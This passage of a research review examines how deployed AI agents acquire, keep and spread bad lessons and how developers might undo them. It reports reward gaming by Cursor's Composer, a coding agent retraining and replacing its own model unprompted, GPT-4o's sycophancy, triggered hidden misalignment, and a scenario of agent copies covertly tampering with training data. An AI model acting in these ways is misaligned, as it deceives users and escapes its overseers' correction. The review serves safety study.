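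One solution is to record which memories the software used to produce each new one. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. When a source turns out to be wrong, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. The new system left none, which its design guarantees as long as its record of origins is complete. Rebuilding was much less successful. After deletions, the system restored 22.4% of the items targeted for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Thorough deletion can therefore also remove useful lessons that were based partly on the bad record.

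Deleted information can sometimes be recovered even when no derived copy of it exists, because other records imply the same thing. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the messages in which users had disclosed facts about themselves, and 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from the rest of the memory. Searching for related messages and deleting those too left 59% to 62% recoverable, even in a system that stored only the original messages and no summaries. Similarly, deleting the file agent's first false success would leave its later episodes of overwriting, and the agent could draw the same rule from them again.

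### Influence that never appears in words

Deletion is even less effective while the agent is still working on a task, because it has already read the record and used it in its summaries and plans. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested this with a user who had ruled out one of two very similar providers and later withdrew that preference. The agent then had to choose between the providers:

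| What happened to the withdrawn preference | Agent still avoided that provider (%) |
|---|---|
| Deleted from long-term memory | 100 |
| Agent told to forget it | 100 |
| Original text removed, agent's own summaries kept | 80 |
| Agent never saw it | 32 |

The agent never mentioned the preference in these tests, so a developer who searched its answers for the preference would have concluded that every repair had worked.

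Yao and colleagues' remedy is to save the state of the session at regular points. The software returns to the last point before the unwanted information arrived, removes the information, and runs the later steps again. If the session has T steps and the information arrived at step τ, this takes

T − τ + 1

steps. An error that entered at step 90 of 100 would require 11. They prove that no exact method can always manage with fewer, unless it can trace how each word influenced what followed. In the provider test, the repaired agent avoided the provider 32% of the time, the same as an agent that had never seen the preference. In their main tests, the method recomputed about a ninth as much text as starting over.

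Rerunning a session can't unsend an email or show what a user would have said if the agent had acted differently. The colleague's lost edits would also stay lost unless someone had a backup.

### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memories

Some agents have a file that describes their own character, which a developer can read and restore in seconds. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring the file also restores the agent's behavior. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini and began with a description that called for careful reasoning and attention to uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for concise, decisive answers, and let the agent save memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

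The agent then answered five questions about risky decisions, such as whether to roll out a security patch with incomplete information. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style:

| Description | Memories | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained was

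(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two thirds. This was a very small test, with one agent model and five questions. It also lacked an important comparison: an agent that kept the original description throughout but met the same users. Such an agent might also have become more decisive, because the memories recorded what those users wanted. The result therefore suggests that memories can outweigh a restored description, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the edit.

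Tallam later ran a similar test with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and 240 responses. This time the memories were 50 ordinary technical questions and answers. Tallam used embeddings, rather than a model's ratings, to measure how far each response was from one written with the original description and no memories. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80.

Those figures are harder to interpret, although they look like stronger evidence. The measure gives the size of a change but not its direction, so a response can count as changed without being more decisive. Tallam acknowledges that almost any addition to the context might have a similar effect, and that the test had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memories.

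Clearing an agent's remembered episodes has a predictable result, as Tallam notes, because the model then receives exactly the same input as it did before they were added. A developer with a full backup of the agent's text can therefore completely undo the effects of later changes to it. But if the developer restores only the agent's description, memories shaped by the edited version can keep influencing the agent.

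### Undoing one weight update

Tallam uses illustrative scores to rate weights as much harder to reverse than memory. That is reasonable for selective repairs, but restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, brings back the old model completely. If training changed only a low-rank adapter, removing the adapter does the same.

The difficulty comes when the model has learned something good since the bad lesson. In the toy agent with two weights, one faulty reward raised the rate of overwriting the colleague's file from 73% to 82%. Suppose a justified complaint then lowers it to 77%. The developer wants to remove the first lesson and keep the second:

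| Repair | Rate of overwriting (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| Restore the checkpoint from before both lessons | 73 |
| Subtract the weight change from the bad lesson | 66 |
| Restore the checkpoint and train on the complaint again | 61 |
| Agent that never had the bad lesson | 61 |

Subtracting the bad update doesn't work because the bad lesson also changed what the agent learned from the complaint. In this example, a complaint moves the weights less when the agent is more likely to overwrite. The only way to get the agent that would have existed without the bad lesson is to go back and repeat the later training, just as Yao and colleagues rerun the later part of a session.

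Undoing a bad lesson in a large model could mean repeating weeks of training. An older method reduces the retraining by dividing the training data among several models and combining their answers. If an example turns out to be bad, only the model that trained on it needs retraining. But a developer has to plan for this before training begins, and each model learns from less data.

### Unlearning

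Unlearning methods are meant to approximate retraining with less computation. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most of them fine-tune the model on the material it should forget. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to produce that material. A good method must also preserve the model's other abilities.

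Material that a model has unlearned often comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which researchers made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and then asked about the others. Recovery rates exceeded 88%. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can partly reverse unlearning. An agent that keeps training on its own work could therefore regain a bad lesson without being trained on the original example again.

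The likely reason is that unlearning often suppresses an answer without removing what produced it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that text on a related subject can then strengthen the old association, even if it contains none of the deleted examples. Some newer methods prepare for this by simulating later fine-tuning during unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds that a model must still be able to learn new tasks, so a method that only makes its weights resist change would be a poor solution for an agent.

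Memory can also undo a repair to the weights. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applied three unlearning methods to two small models and then gave the resulting agents access to stored memories. In five of the six cases, the agents became better at answering questions about material they were supposed to have forgotten. Restoring the instructions in Tallam's experiment had a similar limit, because the remaining memories could still influence the agent.

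These tests mostly concern facts, and a bad disposition may be harder to check for. Further training on good examples, which partly restored safe responses in a self-trained model, can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Some of the models looked aligned on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the original training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

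Mixing the good examples in from the start had a similar effect. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the questions included an instruction to answer in the Python format. Similarly, a file agent retrained to ask permission before overwriting files might pass every general test and still overwrite them without asking in folders that resemble the one where it learned to do so.

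### Blocking a disposition before it forms

It may be easier to stop a model from acquiring a disposition than to remove it later. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares prevention with removal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any bad training, Nadaf compared the model's activations on identical answers, with the speaker described once as reckless and once as cautious. From this comparison, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions for the speaker's character, which were similar across four unrelated subjects.

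Nadaf then trained the model on narrow bad advice, and 27.7% of its answers to other questions were misaligned. With the chosen directions removed from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions gave a rate of 27.5%, so the choice of directions mattered.

However, the model no longer learned the narrow behavior either. Nadaf couldn't tell whether the intervention had blocked misalignment in particular or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. A developer who wanted to teach a useful skill from flawed data could lose the skill along with the misalignment.

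Editing the weights after training was far less effective. Nadaf tried three edits, and all left the disposition in place. One subtracted the part of the weight change that corresponded to the chosen directions, but that part was only 0.3% of the total change. Another tried to clear those directions from the weights. To check whether the disposition was gone, Nadaf pushed the model's activations toward misalignment with increasing strength. The edited model began to favor bad answers at the same strength as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the character directions again, about 97% of the structure was back in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared.

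This is good evidence against these three edits, but not against weight editing in general. All three used the same method to turn activation directions into weight changes. Nadaf didn't edit the part of the weights where the changes from training were concentrated. Nadaf also tested only one model, and judged the edits by the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers instead of by what the model wrote.

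### Correcting the model while it writes

A developer can also leave the weights alone and adjust the activations each time the model writes, which is called activation steering. When Nadaf used steering to remove the character directions from a model that had already learned the bad advice, misalignment fell by 36%. The directions were therefore much more important for forming the disposition than for expressing it, unless steering was just a weaker intervention.

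*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with honesty. The researchers found a direction for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on a version of the model fine-tuned on risky financial data. Steering adjusted the activations only at tokens where they fell on the dishonest side of a threshold. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and two versions of steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%.

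Those scores are well above the original model's, so steering did something other than restore its earlier behavior. The same methods gave similar scores, 81.2% and 75.5%, on a Llama model without the bad training. They seem to have made both models very honest, regardless of what each had learned. That could be very useful, but the experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model's other bad behavior improved too. The version with the higher honesty scores also reduced Llama's general abilities.

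Steering requires access to the model's internals, and it leaves the bad lesson in the weights. The developer also has to know which trait needs correcting. For example, steering along an honesty direction might make the file agent admit that it had overwritten a spreadsheet but leave it no more likely to ask before overwriting another.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used by hundreds of millions of people, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.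 It also found that user memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

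The rollback was fast partly because OpenAI didn't first have to work out which change had caused the sycophancy, but this also meant it couldn't keep the good parts of the update. It lost changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, and would have to add them again in a later update.

A rollback also doesn't fix the process that produced the bad lesson. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and standing instructions as well. Restoring a model's weights leaves in place any memories saved while the faulty version was running. If those memories encourage flattery, someone has to find and clear them separately.

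A bad lesson can reach another model before anyone understands it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. The cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. But the habit also spread to responses without the personality, and the training data for a later model, GPT-5.5, turned out to contain many examples of it.

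OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI employees soon noticed mentions of goblins in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them and published a command that lets users run Codex without that instruction.

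## What changes when agents keep, share and consolidate their own lessons for months?

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because all users shared one set of weights and it had saved a copy. An agent that has kept its own memory for months differs from every other copy of the same model, and its developer may never have tested anything like it. No experiment described so far followed an agent through months of real work, so much of the case for concern rests on argument.

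### Beliefs that change what a value applies to

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that lasting memory can change an agent's values in practice even if nobody intends it. Most of what an agent remembers, such as which folder the reports go in, only helps it do its job. But some beliefs change how it applies a value. In Herd's example, an agent that is helpful, harmless and honest to people concludes that some animals or AI systems are people too, and so applies the same wording very differently. Similarly, the file agent might still ask before changing a colleague's file, yet come to believe that a file nobody has opened for a month no longer belongs to anyone.

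Herd would like to keep agents from learning such beliefs but thinks it would be hard to do so without blocking useful ones. The belief about old files, for example, might be sensible when the agent has to clear a full disk.

When Herd wrote, the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some users reported that ChatGPT had called itself Nova and said it wanted to survive, and its memory feature may have contributed. Herd suggested testing the idea in simple text environments, and later experiments have confirmed part of it. For example, Liang and colleagues found that agents turned permission for one chore into a standing rule and then acted on it. Those experiments covered at most a few sessions before each test of permission, so they don't show how a whole set of values would develop over months. Herd later wrote, in a comment on Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026),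 that he had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning such agents, but still not very optimistic.

### How far an agent can drift, and whether anyone can tell

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in the series "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", discusses continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning while in use. The post calls updates bounded if there is a limit to how far they can move the agent from the version its developer tested, and legible if a person can read what the agent has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short text file is fairly legible, and deleting it restores the tested agent. Unlimited training on each day's work is likely to be neither bounded nor legible, and according to the post, every risk it describes is much more severe in that case.

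In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, with a new evaluation if it moves too far. The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose training raises the file agent's rate of overwriting colleagues' files from 1% to 10% and shifts its choice between two equally good greetings from 50–50 to 90–10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.14 for the first change and 0.37 for the second. If every task includes a greeting but a colleague's file is in the way only once in a hundred tasks, the greeting adds about 250 times as much to the average divergence. A limit on that average could therefore block the harmless change and miss the harmful one. To avoid this, developers would have to measure the specific conduct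 they care about.

### Training that nobody curates

Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove those that reward bad conduct. If an agent trains on its own work after release, the job determines what it learns. The post on safety and alignment compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales.

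Of the three ways the post thinks an agent's values might change, this one has the best evidence. Shao and colleagues' self-trained coding models refused less often after training, even though the training problems were harmless. There is now also an example from a product: Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

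The second trick could also mislead a developer training the file agent. If the developer only counted how often the agent asked before acting, an agent that had learned to avoid penalties would look like one that had learned to respect colleagues' work. To tell them apart, the developer would need to check whether the agent also asks when it has no reason to.

Cursor noticed the problem because Composer was making far fewer edits, and then changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. That seems right for failures users dislike, but the ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic also came from real users. Barez describes a similar risk with refusals. If most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually stop refusing anyone who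 objects.

An agent may be able to start uncurated training without a developer. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced its own model without being told to.

One possible remedy is more character training, which teaches a model how to behave in general. The post suggests adding a small amount before each daily release, and expresses cautious optimism that better methods will make a model's character harder to override. This is still mostly a hope, with only weak support from Shao and colleagues' partial repair of a self-trained model.

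### Reflection that reorganizes goals

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, some people start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare.

Suppose the file agent has separate lessons about spreadsheets, calendar entries and its own drafts, and concludes that they are all about preventing the loss of useful work. This general lesson is better in some ways, since it covers calendars and explains why old drafts don't matter. But the agent might then overwrite a colleague's file without asking whenever a backup exists, even if she would object.

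The post gives several reasons to expect this kind of reflection. An agent's goals can conflict, or people's preferences may not settle what it should do. Its view of the world may also change. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity was nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it made no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. Developers may encourage reflection too. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the model's intended values, Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection. With lasting memory, a model can keep the conclusions it reaches through reflection after the session ends and build on them.

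Herd calls a similar process "value crystallization" and thinks the result could be good or bad and might depend heavily on the order of the agent's experiences. All of this is much more speculative than the argument about training. The post says several other researchers disagree with its view that reflecting on goals would trigger systematization. An agent might need to question a subgoal, such as whether to fix a script before sending a report, without ever questioning its instructions. The experiments with reflections show that agents generalize from incidents, sometimes badly, but none shows an agent reorganizing its values into a theory and then acting on it.

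### Values that spread between copies

If many copies of a model share a memory, one copy's lesson can reach all of them. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), argues that some values would spread better than others. An agent that slightly prefers short variable names has little reason to make later copies share the preference. But an agent with a long-term aim that later copies could help achieve has a reason to leave notes that persuade them to share it. Values that lead agents to seek long-term influence would therefore tend to become more common, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

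In his example, an AI occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It sometimes leaves a note about this in a memory that people can't read, which makes later copies more inclined to act on the objection. Eventually the objection becomes strong enough that copies secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

Whether a value spreads depends on how many later sessions each affected session influences. If the average is 1.5, the number of newly affected sessions grows about 58-fold in ten rounds, while at 0.7 it falls to about 3% of its starting value. Several of Mallen's proposed countermeasures, such as giving groups of copies separate memories or periodically deleting memories, would lower this average. A developer can also look for notes that agents refer to unusually often, or ask the model whether its memory shows signs of a spreading value. The last check could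 fail if the model adopts the value when it reads the note.

Whether lessons are stored in text or in weights also matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people decide which behavior to reward, so one copy of an agent can't easily send a specific message to later copies through the weights. A shared notebook makes this much easier. The post on safety also points out that text is riskier than weights because, if everything that makes an agent distinctive is in a few files, the agent can reproduce itself elsewhere by copying them, without stealing a model's weights.

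Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" in 2025 because there were no clear examples. The closest case in the 2026 post is a set of chatbot personas that encouraged users to share prompts for recreating them, so people had to carry the personas from one conversation to another. OpenAI's goblin habit also passed from one model into another's training data, but nothing suggests the first model was trying to spread it. These cases show that habits can spread, but not that influence-seeking values spread best, which is the crucial step in Mallen's argument.

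### How lasting memory could help

Memory could also make an agent's values easier to supervise. One possible benefit the post lists is that, if memories are in ordinary language, a monitor can check what an agent has learned as well as its current reasoning. This works only if the memories affect the agent's decisions.

Developers could also correct mistakes sooner. If the file agent starts asking about its own drafts, they could retrain it within days instead of adding another line to its standing instructions. But a method that lets an agent learn skills quickly may not work as well for values.

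An agent with a good record of its past could explain its actions better. Some systems remove a model's reasoning from its context after it answers, so if someone later asks why it overwrote a file, the model may not have the information it needs to answer. A longer memory would preserve that information, although the agent would still have to report it honestly.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

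A test at release measures how a model behaves with weights θ and little or no memory. Six months later, users may have an agent with weights θ′ and a large memory M′, so the original result, though correct, would describe a different system from the one they are using.

Testers could give the agent a large artificial memory before release. Mallen doubts that this would be enough, because the notes in a real memory depend on each other. An early note changes what the agent does, which changes what happens next and so what it writes down later. An artificial memory can contain as much text as a real one without reproducing months of these effects.

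Testing every version after release isn't practical either. If 10,000 customers each have an agent that updates daily, there are 300,000 versions a month. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose instead to test how an agent changes. Before release, testers would run many copies through long series of simulated sessions. Some sessions would follow a script, some would have simulated users who react to the agent, and some would let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the learning and measure the agent's abilities and tendencies.

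They would then use these histories to train a monitor that predicts how an agent's conduct will change, given its current state and what it is about to encounter. After release, the monitor would warn developers if an agent was heading towards bad behavior, or if its future conduct had become hard to predict.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two problems that could defeat this plan. One is that small differences may grow. If the gap between two copies of an agent doubled every session, a difference of 0.01 percentage points in how often they overwrite files would exceed 10 points after ten sessions. No monitor could then measure the agent accurately enough to predict its behavior far ahead.

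The other is that copies may settle into different stable habits. For the agent that averages its records, one false success was enough to start a self-reinforcing habit of overwriting, so two copies that differ by a single record could end up with opposite habits. If every simulated user complained promptly, testers would see only the good habit. They can't rule out a bad habit however many good histories they see, though a single bad history would prove it possible.

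Developers could design agents to avoid these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience an agent accumulates, pausing or reversing its learning when the monitor becomes uncertain, and using update rules that shrink differences over time. If each session removed a tenth of the difference between two copies, a gap of 40 points would fall to 14 after ten sessions. Such an agent can be easy to predict because it forgets quickly, but this also makes it easy to corrupt. The model of habit that favors recent events already behaves this way, and seven contrary rewards were enough to undo its good record.

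Pacchiardi and colleagues present a research plan but report no tests of it. They recommend starting with current agents, which would at least show how serious the two problems are in practice.

### Are notes enough?

Many of these risks would be smaller if agents could learn what they need from text. The pseudonymous writer HunterJay argues for this approach in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). After each task, the agent writes a few short notes that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half has room for 50 days of notes. At 1,000 tokens a day, there is room for 500 days. By then, the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them.

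HunterJay thinks agents have had trouble with this mainly because they weren't good enough at writing and using notes. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment that fits this view. An older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept only 10, mostly plans and tested rules, and got much further. But good notes don't help if the agent doesn't see them. In another test Lorica describes, the software chose six memory entries before it saw each puzzle. When a familiar puzzle came back and the right rule was in memory, the software supplied it only 40 times out of 154.

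Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that some learning requires changes to the weights. He distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of thinking. In a thought experiment from the comments on his post, someone trains a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the subject. A model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to write each token. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on earlier ideas, and Byrnes doubts the model could work through all of them in one pass. It then has to start again for the next token with the same weights. A human student can keep improving because her brain changes as she studies.

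One commenter replied that a model can write itself explanations that help later passes, and that training could make it better at this. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain explanations. The disagreement remains open because nobody had run the experiment. Knoche describes a result that gives some support to changing the weights. A model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in its context, and it largely lost the first when it started on the second. Adding parts whose weights updated at different speeds restored most of what it had lost.

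HunterJay and Byrnes are mostly discussing different kinds of work. An agent that answers a company's phones needs to learn the company's habits, while Byrnes has in mind a century of new science. The lesson about the colleague's spreadsheet is closer to learning a company's habits. A language model already has concepts of ownership, deadlines and annoyance, so a note can describe how they apply in this office, though the model may not follow it reliably.

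Notes may also become harder to read. HunterJay suggests training models to write better notes by scoring how well a fresh copy performs with them, with a penalty for length. As he points out, this could encourage dense notes that people struggle to understand. The score doesn't depend on whether a person can read the notes.

### Fast memory and slow weights

Human brains seem to combine both kinds of learning. According to complementary learning systems theory, proposed in 1995, the hippocampus quickly stores individual events and keeps similar ones distinct. The cortex learns slowly from many events as the brain replays them, often during sleep. If the cortex learned each event quickly, new memories would overwrite old knowledge, much as training causes catastrophic forgetting in a neural network. Learning slowly from a mix of events lets the cortex pick up what they have in common. Replay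 helps the two-weight toy agent in much the same way.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design for AI in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*. The agent has a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for past experience. It learns quickly by storing and retrieving memories. Occasionally, when it has accumulated enough experience and isn't busy, it consolidates its memories by replaying them and training the core model on them. Self-distillation is one way it could do this. Dorovatas and colleagues expect rare updates to cause less forgetting than constant ones, but they report no experiments.

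*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested improving the text in a model's context while training its weights by reinforcement learning, so that the text could hold task-specific lessons. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this needed as little as a third of the training data on reasoning tasks and kept the weights closer to the original model, with up to 70% less Kullback–Leibler divergence. These results concern reasoning ability, but they suggest that keeping some lessons in text can help limit how far training changes the weights.

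Consolidation makes lessons harder to trace. Before consolidation, a manager can find the spreadsheet episode, see who complained and delete the record if the complaint was mistaken. Afterwards, the agent may ask before overwriting a file even though nothing in its memory mentions files. Dorovatas and colleagues suggest that an agent could then compress or eventually discard the episodes to save space, which would remove the evidence for the lesson. They rate removing a single item as easy when memories are separate and difficult when they share weights. A consolidated lesson can also affect people it was never meant for. If one company says its shared folder contains only disposable copies, and the developer trains a common model on that company's episodes, the agent may become more willing to overwrite files at another company.

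However, consolidation happens rarely and developers can schedule it, so they have a chance to intervene. A developer can read the lessons before training on them, leave out any that apply to only one customer, and test the new model before anyone uses it. The developer can also keep the old weights and an archive of the episodes, even if the agent no longer retrieves them. If the spreadsheet complaint later turns out to be wrong, the developer can restore the old weights and consolidate again without it. This takes storage and computing time, and requires keeping records that some users may have asked the company to delete.
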